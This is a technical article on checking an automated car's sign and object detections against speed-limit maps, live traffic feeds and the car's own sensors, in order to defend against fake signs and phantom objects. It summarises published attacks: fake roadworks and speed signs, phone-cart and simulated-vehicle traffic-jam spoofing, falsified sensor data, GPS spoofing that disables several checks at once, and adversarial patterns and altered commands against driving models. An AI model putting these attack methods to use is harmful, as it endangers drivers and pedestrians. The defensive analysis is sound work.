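With that reservation, the next table is based on three assumptions: the map contradicts genuine signs as often as the three cars displayed a wrong limit where the limit changed, one speed sign in 10,000 is fake, and the map catches every fake.

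| Car | False alarms per 10,000 genuine signs | False alarms for a driver who passes 20 signs a day |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 970 | About 2 a day |
| Tesla Model Y | 1,740 | 3 or 4 a day |
| MG ZS | 2,570 | About 5 a day |

Even the BMW would reject nearly a thousand genuine signs for each fake one. If the car asked the driver to settle several conflicts a day, the driver would soon stop reading the question. Al-Ani says that drivers already turn speed assistance off because it is wrong too often.

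More frequent map updates would help with permanent changes to speed limits. If 4% of limits changed each year and the map was updated once a year, about 2% of its entries would be out of date on average. Updating it every three months would reduce that to 0.5%. Euro NCAP gives one point for over-the-air updates at least once a quarter and two points if the car continuously streams speed-limit data.

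Ordinary maps contain almost none of the temporary speed limits at roadworks, so a map check would reject nearly all genuine roadworks signs, however low its average false alarm rate. These are also the most dangerous signs to ignore, because the car would pass the workers at the road's normal speed. Live feeds can include some temporary limits, but a car can't rely on them to list every roadworks site.

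The map can do less harm if the car uses it only to block signs that show a higher limit than the map does. This rule would let nearly all roadworks signs through, because they show a lower limit, and it would still stop the false 90 km/h sign on the 30 km/h street. The remaining false alarms would come mostly from signs that the camera misread as too high, or from places where the authority had raised the limit since the last map update. In those places, the car would drive too slowly until something confirmed the new limit.

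The car could also tolerate small differences, for example by flagging a sign only if its limit is more than 20 km/h above the map's. If the Tesla's map was usually wrong by the same 10 mph as its display, this tolerance would remove most of its false alarms. But an attacker who knew the rule could add 20 km/h to any limit. On a 30 km/h street, the car would accept a fake 50 km/h sign. If it braked at 7 m/s² after a one-second reaction, it would need 28 m to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 13 m from 30 km/h.

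## Using live traffic data as a further reference

Live traffic data shows how fast vehicles have been going in the last few minutes, while a speed-limit map records how fast they are allowed to go. If vehicles have been passing a spot on a motorway at 110 km/h, a stop sign detected there by the camera is probably a false detection.

### How the data is made

Live traffic speeds come from phones, navigation apps, fleet vehicles with satellite receivers and connected cars, according to the National Academies' *Vehicle Probe Data Primer* (2025), a guide for US transport agencies. Each device reports its position as it moves. A data company matches these positions to roads and calculates an average speed for each stretch, typically once a minute.

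One common way to average speeds is to divide the total distance driven by the total time taken. Suppose one car crosses a 2 km stretch in 72 seconds (100 km/h) and another takes 360 seconds (20 km/h). Together they drive 4 km in 432 seconds, an average of 33 km/h, although the simple average of their speeds is 60 km/h. The slow car counts for more because it spends longer on the stretch. The companies keep their actual methods secret, and the primer calls them a black box.

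For each stretch of road, a feed usually gives the current speed, the usual speed and the speed to expect without traffic. It also gives a score that shows whether the "current" speed comes from live reports or past records. The score matters on quiet roads. *Roads Management Insights concepts* explains that Google's estimates rely more on historical data where live signals are scarce. A car that ignored the score might check a new sign against traffic recorded before the sign went up.

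Sharma, Ahsani and Rawat (2017), in *Evaluation of Opportunities and Challenges of Using INRIX Data*, compared INRIX's traffic feed with road sensors in Nebraska. They called the lack of real-time data a critical problem and found the feed less reliable at night. The feed also detected everyday congestion better than congestion caused by incidents, which is a problem for checking signs because temporary signs often go up after an incident. According to the primer, data from connected cars has probably improved such feeds since then.

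The feeds also lag behind actual traffic. In December 2023, the Eastern Transportation Coalition, a partnership of 19 US states and the District of Columbia, measured the delay on a freeway in Atlanta. During 101 slowdowns, it compared five companies' data with speeds from Bluetooth sensors that timed vehicles between pairs of points. The coalition certified the delay for the two companies that delivered their data live. Their feeds took an average of 1.1 and 2.4 minutes to show the start of a slowdown, compared with 3.4 to 7.1 minutes in the coalition's earlier tests. The map company TomTom, which distributes the coalition's report, supplied the data for the faster feed.

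These are probably close to the best figures a car could expect. About 128,000 vehicles a day use the freeway, and most of the delay arises while a company processes the position reports, a step whose length depends on how many vehicles send them. The coalition also measured the delay from when vehicles left a stretch. Measuring from when they entered would add their driving time, which is four minutes for a 2-mile (3.2 km) stretch at 30 mph (48 km/h).

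### Testing a sign against the speed of traffic

A simple test compares the number on a sign with the speed of traffic:

*z* = (*m* − *L*) / *s*

A car can check a speed limit sign against live traffic by calculating *z* = (*m* − *L*)/*s*, where *m* is the average speed on the stretch, *L* is the limit on the sign and *s* is the usual spread of speeds. If traffic averages 110 km/h with a spread of 10 km/h, a 50 km/h sign gives a *z* of 6 and a 90 km/h sign gives 2. Many drivers exceed the limit by a little, so a car might treat a sign as doubtful only when *z* is above 3.

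A stop sign should also noticeably lower traffic's average speed, even over a long stretch. At 110 km/h, a car covers 2 km in about 65 seconds. If it stops at a sign on the way, braking at 2 m/s², waiting three seconds and accelerating at 1.5 m/s², it takes about 86 seconds and averages 83 km/h. In Atlanta, the five companies' speeds were typically wrong by about 3 mph (5 km/h), so a drop of 27 km/h would stand out.

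The test can reject a genuine sign for several reasons. If workers put up a 50 km/h sign two minutes ago, the feed may still show 110 km/h. Drivers may ignore the sign, and if they pass it at 85 km/h, *z* is 3.5. A limit that covers only 200 m has little effect on a 3 km average. According to the National Academies, it is also hard to get separate speeds for each lane from the feeds, so a limit for one closed lane may not show up.

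Signs that show too high a speed limit need a different comparison, because slow traffic may just be a queue. The car can compare the sign with the feed's estimate of the speed without traffic. If that estimate is 32 km/h, a 90 km/h sign is hard to believe, as on the street in the Mobileye experiment. But a narrow country lane may have a legal limit of 90 km/h even though its bends keep everyone below 60 km/h.

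| The camera detects | The traffic data shows | What the car can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A stop sign on a motorway | 110 km/h | The sign is probably false |
| A 50 km/h sign on a motorway | 110 km/h and no roadworks | The sign is doubtful but may be new |
| A 50 km/h sign on a motorway | 110 km/h and reported roadworks | The sign is credible |
| A 90 km/h sign in a town | 32 km/h when the road is clear | The sign is probably false |
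| A pedestrian in a motorway lane | 110 km/h | Nothing about the pedestrian |

The last row matters most for safety. As with a road-layout map, a car should never use traffic data to dismiss a person or an obstacle.

The car's own sensors are often better than a live traffic feed because they can measure the ground speed of surrounding vehicles with almost no delay. If three cars ahead drive past a "stop sign" at 110 km/h, the car can detect this without the feed. The feed could add the most when no other vehicle is in view, but the road is then likely to be quiet, so the feed has little data. It is more useful when lorries block the view or a group of cars has just passed out of sight. The car also has to know its own position to look up the right stretch of road.

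### Warnings of roadworks and other hazards

Some feeds report events as well as speeds. A warning of roadworks ahead makes an unexpected 50 km/h sign credible, even if no map lists it. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence against the sign, because a car can't rely on the feeds to list every site.

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol gives cars up to three of the 40 points for driver assistance if they send and receive such warnings. The warnings cover ten hazards, including construction zones, objects on the road, stopped vehicles, crashes, traffic jams and drivers going the wrong way. Cars can exchange them over the mobile network through a shared European data pool, or directly with other vehicles by short-range radio. A car that uses only one of these routes can earn at most 2.5 points. Cars can earn a further half point for displaying the speed limits on variable signs, including those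 at roadworks.

The protocol therefore rewards part of the outside confirmation that Nassi and colleagues found missing in 2020. But it only requires the car to inform the driver in good time, not to compare the warnings with its camera's detections.

Euro NCAP gives no "sending" points for events that drivers report by hand, so the car has to gather the information itself to earn them. This keeps out reports invented by drivers, but a fake roadworks sign that fooled one car's camera might still lead to a false warning, just as it could end up in a crowd-built sign inventory. A receiving car could guard against this by ignoring warnings based on a single detected sign.

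### No measured benefit so far

No published experiment seems to have used live traffic data to validate a camera's detections, so the check's true and false positive rates are unknown, and the case for it rests only on the reasoning above.

In the closest work, *Map Attribute Validation using Historic Floating Car Data and Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Esselborn, Misera and colleagues propose checking map entries, rather than camera readings, against the speeds of cars that have driven the road. They aim to give better information to functions that plan a car's speed. *Probe based variable speed sign value* (Fowe, Capota and Stenneth, 2021), a patent held by the map company HERE, goes further and describes how to estimate the limit on a variable speed sign from the speeds of nearby vehicles. A car could compare this estimate with its camera's reading, but the patent is not evidence that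 the method works well.

An experiment would need recorded drives with camera images, the traffic feed as it stood at each moment, and a set of fake signs. It would also need many genuine roadworks signs, since those are the genuine signs the check is most likely to reject.

### A handcart full of phones

Anyone with a phone can contribute to live traffic data, including with false data. In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert demonstrated this with 99 phones in a handcart. As the cart moved slowly through the city, Google Maps showed a traffic jam on nearly empty streets. In the accompanying text in *Google Maps Hacks*, Ahlert (2020) describes the effect as turning a green street red, so that navigation sends cars another way.

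Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams on Google* (2020) reports that the false jam appeared only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. When a single car drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again. Passing cars would therefore protect a busy road, at least against phones moved at walking pace. However, Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) says that others later repeated the effect, in one case with only 20 phones.

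Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam although there were hardly any cars. The crowd's phones had caused the false reading by accident. A car that checked road signs against live traffic data would meet the same kind of error near marches and street festivals.

### Invented vehicles on Waze

An attacker may not need real phones to fake a traffic jam. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested the navigation app Waze with software that imitated phones in moving cars. They worked on rural roads in the early morning and stopped if a real user came near. On every road they tried, in Texas, five other US states and Canada, one simulated slow car created a traffic jam on the map.

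They then mixed slow and fast invented cars to see how Waze combined conflicting speeds. The results fitted this formula:

speed shown = (*v* × *a* + *u* × *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the number of cars in the larger group, *v* is that group's speed, *b* is the number in the smaller group and *u* is the average speed of all the cars. With three cars at 10 mph and two at 65 mph, the average is 32 mph, but the formula gives about 19 mph. If the fast cars are in the majority, three to two, it gives about 56 mph, well above the 40 mph at which Waze showed a jam on a highway. The majority therefore has more influence than in a plain average, which helps genuine drivers on a busy road and an attacker on a quiet one.

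A false jam also stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by. In one test, three slow invented cars kept a jam there for all 50 minutes, although two others were passing at normal speed. The jam disappeared within two to five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal.

False reports of events matter more for checking signs than false traffic jams do. Wang and colleagues found that false reports of crashes, construction and objects on the road passed from Waze to Google Maps without verification, but false jams did not. An attacker could therefore have put up a fake roadworks sign and filed a false report of roadworks, so that the sign matched the traffic data. The experiments are about ten years old, and both services may have changed since.

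The researchers proposed a defence in which the service occasionally asks two phones to confirm that they are close together. Over time, these confirmations link real phones into a network. Invented phones can't be physically close to real ones, so they connect to the network only through the few real devices that the attacker owns. In simulations, this made groups of invented phones detectable. The defence would do less against Weckert's handcart, because all 99 phones were real and could have confirmed that they were close to others.

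An attacker may not need to falsify the traffic feed. If a fake 50 km/h sign on a motorway slows enough cars, accurate data from their phones will show slow traffic, and the feed will make the sign look genuine to the cars behind. The check is therefore most useful for the first few cars to reach the sign, before the feed shows a slowdown.

### A small false slowdown and a large error in the forecast

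Some traffic data comes from roadside sensors, which attackers might also falsify. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, studied neural networks that predict traffic speeds from such sensors. He changed the data from five neighbouring sensors on a freeway, and from the sensors next to them, lowering the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph. The experiment used only recorded data, so it did not test an attack on real sensors.

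The table shows the effect on the forecast, with the time it would take to drive five miles (8 km) at each speed.

| | Speed | Time for five miles |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 mph (110 km/h) | 4.4 minutes |
| Falsified readings | 58.6 mph (94 km/h) | 5.1 minutes |
| Forecast with no defence | 31 mph (50 km/h) | 9.7 minutes |
| Forecast by a network trained on this kind of attack | 53.9 mph (87 km/h) | 5.6 minutes |
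| Forecast with a neighbour-based check | 60.3 mph (97 km/h) | 5.0 minutes |

The undefended network treated a mild slowdown as the beginning of a jam. The neighbour-based check, called VetTraffic, compares each sensor's readings with its own recent ones and with those of the sensors before and after it on the road. A real slowdown spreads from one sensor to the next, but a false one often doesn't. VetTraffic gives each reading a suspicion score and passes the score to the forecasting network, which can then rely less on doubtful readings without discarding them.

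The check removed most of the exaggeration, but the forecast was still nearly 8 mph too low and closer to the false readings than to the truth. The check raised no false alarms on the slowest quarter of the genuine data and flagged 62 to 100% of the falsified readings. That quarter is probably mostly ordinary congestion, and Zhang acknowledges that a genuine event could resemble an attack and be flagged. The check also helped little on the Los Angeles data, which was the noisiest.

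The case shows why a car should compare a sign with current speeds rather than forecasts. Google explains that live estimates don't show what traffic will be like 10, 20 or 50 minutes into a journey, so Google Maps also uses past traffic patterns and machine learning to predict it. A fake 50 km/h sign would still look doubtful against the falsified readings of 94 km/h, with a *z* above 4, but it would exactly match the undefended forecast of 50 km/h.

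## Combining the checks and measuring what each adds

A car can run several of these checks on the same sign, but it then has to combine their results into one decision. The checks will sometimes disagree, and each flags some genuine signs. The software therefore has to weigh each check's alarm by how often that check flags fake signs and how often it flags genuine ones.

### From several alarms to one probability

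The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm is the share of fakes that the check flags divided by the share of genuine signs that it flags. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the software can multiply the odds that the sign is fake by the ratio for each check:

odds after the checks = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

When a useful check raises no alarm, it also changes the odds, lowering the chance that the sign is fake. Its ratio is then the share of fakes it misses divided by the share of genuine signs it passes, which is less than 1. The table shows both ratios for three checks, using assumed rates.

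| Check | Fakes flagged | Genuine signs flagged | Ratio with an alarm | Ratio without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 98% | 5% | 19.6 | 0.021 |
| Size | 60% | 2% | 30 | 0.41 |
| Live traffic | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |

Suppose one in a million detected signs is fake, and all three checks raise an alarm for a sign. The alarms multiply the odds that it is fake by 19.6 × 30 × 16 = 9,408, which turns odds of 1 to a million into about 1 to 106. The chance that the sign is fake is still only about 0.9%.

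Counting signs gives the same answer. A billion detected signs would include 1,000 fakes, and 470 of those would fail all three checks. About 50,000 genuine signs would also fail all three, so more than 99 out of 100 signs that failed every check would be genuine.

The result depends heavily on how rare fakes are. If one sign in 100,000 were fake, three alarms would mean an 8.6% chance that the sign was fake. At one in 10,000 the chance would be 48%, and at one in 1,000 it would be 90%. Nobody seems to have counted fake signs on real roads, so a carmaker would have to guess the rate.

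The ratios also show how much each check adds. Based on the other two alarms alone, the chance of a fake would be 0.03% without the size check, 0.05% without the map and 0.06% without the traffic check. The size check catches the fewest fakes in this example but adds the most, because it rarely flags a genuine sign. But a full-size printed sign passes the size check as easily as a genuine sign does, so if every attacker used one, the check's ratio would be 1 and its alarm would not be evidence of a fake.

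A simpler method is to reject the sign when the number of alarms reaches a set threshold. The next table uses the same assumed rates.

| The car rejects a sign after | Fakes rejected | Genuine signs rejected | For a driver who passes 20 genuine signs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 99.8% | 11.6% | 2 or 3 wrong rejections a day |
| At least two alarms | 91% | 0.44% | One about every 11 days |
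| Three alarms | 47% | 0.005% | One about every 1,000 days |

Requiring two alarms stops nine fakes in ten and rarely bothers the driver. But if one sign in a million is fake, the car would still reject nearly 5,000 genuine signs for each fake.

### What each mistake costs

Rejecting a sign makes sense if

odds that the sign is fake > cost of rejecting a genuine sign / cost of accepting a fake

After three alarms, the odds that the sign is fake are 1 to 106. The car should therefore reject the sign only if accepting a fake would be more than 106 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine sign.

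A sign that raises the speed limit can easily meet this condition. If a car on a 30 km/h street rejects a genuine 50 km/h sign and stays at 30 for the next 500 m, the journey takes 24 seconds longer. That delay costs €0.10 if the driver's time is worth €15 an hour. After three alarms, rejecting the sign is worthwhile if accepting a fake would do more than about €11 of harm on average.

A full-size printed sign would pass the size check, so only the map and the traffic data would raise alarms. The odds that the sign is fake would then be about 1 to 7,800, and refusing it would be worthwhile only if the expected harm from obeying a fake exceeded about €780. For a fake 90 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street, a 1 in 4,000 chance of a €3 million crash gives an expected harm of €750, which is almost enough. The car can therefore often refuse a higher limit even when the sign is probably genuine.

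For a pedestrian, by contrast, wrongly ignoring the detection is the worse mistake. Suppose it is 10,000 times as bad as braking for a phantom. The car should then ignore the detection only if the odds are more than 10,000 to 1 that the pedestrian is fake. If one detected pedestrian in a million is fake, the checks would need a combined ratio of about ten billion, roughly a million times the ratio in the sign example. No realistic set of checks comes close, so the car should treat the pedestrian as real.

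Stop signs and lower limits are harder, because rejecting a genuine one and obeying a fake one can both hurt someone.

### Responses between accepting and rejecting

The car can also wait for more images, slow gently, warn the driver or hand over control. Each of these usually disrupts the drive more than the one before, so the software can start with the least disruptive and go further if the doubt remains.

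Waiting helps the size check most, because its error shrinks as the car drives towards the sign. But a faster car has less time to wait. If a detector can read a sign from 30 m away, the sign stays readable for 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.9 seconds at 120 km/h. A camera taking 20 images a second would capture 72 images of the sign at the lower speed and 18 at the higher.

*AdROD* (2026) shows this effect in a simulator, where a car approached a stop sign carrying patches meant to confuse the detector. One version of its defence has to track the sign before it can work. At higher speeds, fewer images contained the sign, and the defence had difficulty establishing a track. The test covered only low to moderate speeds. Because the sign was genuine, the test shows how waiting can hinder the defence but not how well waiting exposes a fake sign.

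A fake that works from further away gives the car more time to test it, but also to react to it. Ma and colleagues found that their generated signs consistently fooled a detector from up to 30 m away, while signs from an older method worked only from about 15 m.

More images don't necessarily provide more independent evidence. Suppose the software multiplied the odds by the size check's ratio of 30 for every image that raised an alarm. After five alarms, it would put the chance of a fake at 96%, even if one badly drawn box at the beginning had caused all five. The software should instead calculate one size from all the images and count that as one result.

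The car may also react before it has finished checking. Zhang and colleagues analyse an attack in which false lidar signals make a car detect a vehicle that isn't there. Attackers have difficulty creating a false vehicle within 5 m of the car, where it would trigger hard braking directly. But if the false vehicle is further away and moving, the prediction software can predict a collision, and the car brakes hard anyway. The check therefore has to finish before the prediction step, or the planning software has to allow for the possibility that the vehicle isn't real.

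Slowing gently gives the car more time to check a sign. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects an unlisted stop sign 60 m ahead and brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds while it runs the checks. It is then 34 m from the sign at 43 km/h, and can still stop by braking at 2.1 m/s². If it had kept its speed, it would be 32 m away and have to brake at 3.0 m/s². If the sign turns out to be fake, the car has slowed by only 7 km/h.

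A warning leaves the decision to the driver, but drivers ignore warnings that come too often. At the assumed rates, warning the driver after any alarm would produce two or three warnings a day, while waiting for two alarms would produce about one every 11 days.

Handing over control works only if the driver is ready to take it. In the two fatal Ford crashes of 2024, neither driver braked for the stopped car. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, and its last resort is to stop, which can be dangerous in moving traffic.

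### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the ratios gives a wrong answer if one fault can affect several checks. The car needs its own position to judge whether an object is in a plausible place, to look up a sign or limit on a map, and to find the right stretch of road in the traffic data. One wrong satellite position can therefore disable all three checks, which is called a *common-mode failure*.

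The checks can fail together even without an attacker. Suppose the car's estimated position is on the wrong road for 1% of signs, and the map and traffic checks then both raise an alarm. If each check still flags 5% of genuine signs overall, these two will both flag 1.2% of genuine signs, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. When all three checks raise an alarm, the chance that the sign is fake is then 0.2% instead of 0.9%.

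An attacker can use the same weakness to prevent alarms. Suppose a car is on a 30 km/h street, but a false satellite signal places it on a parallel main road where the limit is 90 km/h. A fake 90 km/h sign on the street now agrees with both the map and the traffic data. Software that treated this as two independent confirmations would multiply the odds that the sign is fake by 0.021 × 0.21, making them about 225 times lower. It would be far more likely to accept the sign than if it had run neither check.

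The car should therefore skip every check that uses its position, including the map comparison, until another source has confirmed that position. Even when the position seems sound, the software should treat the map and traffic checks as a pair and use one ratio for both, measured from how often they flag the same sign.

The checks share other inputs besides the car's position. Wheel speed affects the size check, the ground speed calculated for other vehicles and, when the car is using dead reckoning, the car's position. An error in a bounding box changes both the object's calculated size and its place on the map.

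Crowd-built maps and live traffic data can also share a source, because both use reports from other road users. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that create many fake drivers with false GPS positions to mislead a map updated in real time. Other attacks intercept and alter the messages that cars send to the map server. Either kind of attack could make a false map entry agree with false traffic data.

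Some checks do not need the car's position. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that use only the sequence of detections. One flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing, and another learns the usual size of a box in each part of the image. A false satellite signal does not affect these monitors, but they still depend on the camera.

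### What each reference can catch

The table compares the references. A "solid fake" is a full-size object, such as a printed sign on a post.

| Reference | Fakes it can catch | Fakes that pass | What makes it wrong | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own speed | Pictures of the wrong size, "people" moving at the speed of a car | Solid fakes | Wheel slip, tampering with the wheel sensors or the car's network | PercepGuard flagged 99.35% of adaptive fakes and about 8% of genuine objects in simulation |
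| Inertial sensors | Figures lying flat on the road, pictures at the wrong distance | Solid fakes | Drift, sound that shakes the sensor | PhyScout detected an invented object in simulation, but nobody showed it a phantom |
| Satellite position | None by itself, but it places objects on the map | Any fake near a matching map entry | Tall buildings, tunnels, false satellite signals | Detection of false positions, not of fake objects |
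| Road-layout map and sign inventory | Unlisted signs, lane lines that lead into oncoming traffic | Fakes near a listed sign of the same type, pedestrians | Wrong position, changed streets, false reports | How quickly maps go out of date |
| Speed-limit map | Signs with a false limit | Signs that agree with the map | Wrong position, old entries, roadworks | The limit shown by three cars was right at 74 to 90% of changes |
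| Live traffic data | Stop signs and very low limits in fast traffic | Signs on quiet roads, fakes that have already slowed the traffic | Wrong position, delay, invented vehicles | Nothing for signs |

Researchers have tested how well the car's speed and inertial sensors expose attacks on the camera, but a solid fake passes both checks. The maps could catch some solid fakes, but researchers have measured only how accurate and up to date the maps are. The rates for the map and traffic checks in the worked example are therefore guesses.

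### Results that cannot be ranked

An *ablation* removes one part of a system and repeats the same test, so that any change in the result comes from that part. PercepGuard did better when it also used the car's own speed, but that comparison isn't an ablation because the researchers also switched from real to simulated video. The experiment that falsified one sensor at a time is better evidence of what each check adds.

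The other results for PercepGuard come from different data and different attacks. *Fight Fire with Fire* gives an F1 score for tracks that its researchers had to construct, a task they call non-trivial. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* doesn't change an object's class, so PercepGuard's low detection rate there is weak evidence of how it would do against a phantom. The same paper proposes a different check that tests whether the vehicle's apparent movement is physically possible.

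The low detection rate in *FlyTrap* applies only to the version of the attack designed to evade PercepGuard. PercepGuard detected the basic version well, and it raised fewer false alarms than in its original tests. *FlyTrap* attributes the drop in false alarms to its recordings, which follow a single object, whereas the original videos show busy traffic. Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate transfers from one dataset to the other.

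F1 scores have another problem, because they depend on the proportion of test cases that are fake. A check that flags 99% of fakes and 5% of genuine objects has an F1 score of 0.97 when half the cases are fake, but about 0.00004 when one in a million is.

To rank the references fairly, researchers would have to run the same recordings through every combination of checks, which means eight runs for three checks. The recordings would need to include both fakes and genuine signs, and some of the fakes would have to come from attackers who knew which checks were running.

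### Driving models that take speed and maps as inputs

An *end-to-end* driving model, a single neural network that turns camera images into a planned path or driving commands, may have no separate detection to test. But many of these models also receive the car's speed. *DriveZero* (2026), for example, uses camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command such as "turn left". Such a model could in principle learn to reject an object whose image doesn't fit the car's movement.

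Models that use only the current set of images, such as DriveZero, can't learn the size check, because measuring an object's size from the car's speed requires images from at least two moments.

Experiments with false speeds suggest that models don't compare camera images with speed well, even when they have earlier images. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a model called VAD on recorded drives. Replacing all the camera images with blank ones hardly changed VAD's planned paths, but changing the speed altered them greatly. In almost three-quarters of the recordings the car drove more or less straight, so a model could do well by continuing at the same speed.

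Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, built a model to reduce this dependence. It plans one path using the car's speed and one without it, then combines them. The table shows the average distance, over the next three seconds, between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

| Speed given to the model | VAD | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
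| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

The new model did better in every row, but its error when given a false speed of zero was still almost nine times its normal error. The images showed the street moving past, which should have been enough to reveal that the speed was wrong. In a simulator where the models' decisions affected what happened next, a false speed of zero cut VAD's driving score from 44 to 15 and the new model's from 49 to 20.

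For these models, the car's speed is more a single point of failure than a check on the camera, though an attacker would still have to falsify the speed. Neither study tested the models with a fake object, so the results don't show whether a correct speed helps a model resist one.

Maps also improve these models' scores. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) compares different inputs to one planner on NAVSIM, a test based on short recorded scenes. The planner scored 72.9 with only the car's own motion and the navigation command, 86.6 with an HD map added, and 93.7 with cameras instead of the map. It scored 91.1 with stored information from earlier drives through the same place instead of the current images.

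The planner with stored information could not detect the traffic around it, so it would have ignored every real pedestrian as well as every phantom. The result is therefore better evidence about the test than about safety. On Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer routes and more interaction with other vehicles, the planner successfully completed 9.5% of routes with stored information and 30.5% with cameras.

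*MAP* (2025) reports a more ordinary ablation, in which removing either the map or the car's motion data made planning worse. But its map is built from the car's cameras, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. Lou and colleagues found that their roadside torch and board also impaired an end-to-end model that builds its map from cameras.

The best evidence that an outside reference protects a driving model comes from simple rules outside the network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three driving programs in the Carla simulator by placing printed patterns in the scene. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of each program's network. Patterns meant to stop the car worked on all three.

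Patterns meant to steer the car out of its lane did not work on two programs, TCP and NEAT. The patterns changed the direction the networks chose, but both programs have a rule that compares this direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route, and uses the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched the rule off in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rule, probably because of how its controller turns a planned path into steering.

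This is a real ablation, because only the rule changed. The test covers two places in one simulated town, and the patterns were not fake objects. Wong and colleagues also calculated that the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations. The rule could not prevent the false stops, because a route point shows where to go but not whether the road is clear. They assumed the attacker couldn't change the GPS readings. With a false position, the same rule could steer the car the wrong way.

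Giving the network more inputs offers less protection. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of two programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, by blurring them, disturbing them with simulated electromagnetic interference and digitally adding ghost objects. The worst result across all the attacks was a 99% drop in driving score. Wong and colleagues list both programs as using lidar and GPS route points, so those inputs did not prevent the failures.

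*Off the Rails* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the scene. On one recorded drive, a printed pattern succeeded against all four planners tested. Across many drives, one planner lost at most 3.3% of its score, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of making one pattern that works everywhere, not to a robust planner. On the single drive, even a random pattern counted as a complete success against one planner, though it did not increase collisions, so the success rate alone can be misleading.

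A check can also run beside an end-to-end model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, calculate whether each object could physically affect the car's plan:

plausibility = detection confidence × the larger of (overlap with the car's path, urgency) × weight for the type of object

Urgency rises as the time to contact falls. CADET then removes each object in turn and measures how much the planned path changes. If an object changes the path a lot but has low plausibility, CADET can hide it from the planner.

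On a planner called SparseDrive, relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in some single frames an irrelevant object moved the planned path as much as a relevant one. A picture on a roadside billboard could have this effect, and CADET might remove it. But CADET takes objects' positions and speeds from the planner's own perception, so a phantom pedestrian in the car's lane would have a high plausibility. CADET deliberately never hides such objects, which protects real pedestrians but also means that it can't expose the most dangerous phantoms.

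An attacker could also falsify the navigation command. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that altered commands misled the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 about as often as the paper's other text attacks did, with similar effects on safety. An attacker may be able to change the command indirectly. Deng and colleagues describe a device that shifts a car's GPS position slightly so that its navigation system chooses another route. An end-to-end model that follows the navigation system's commands would then drive that route, even if its cameras were working correctly.
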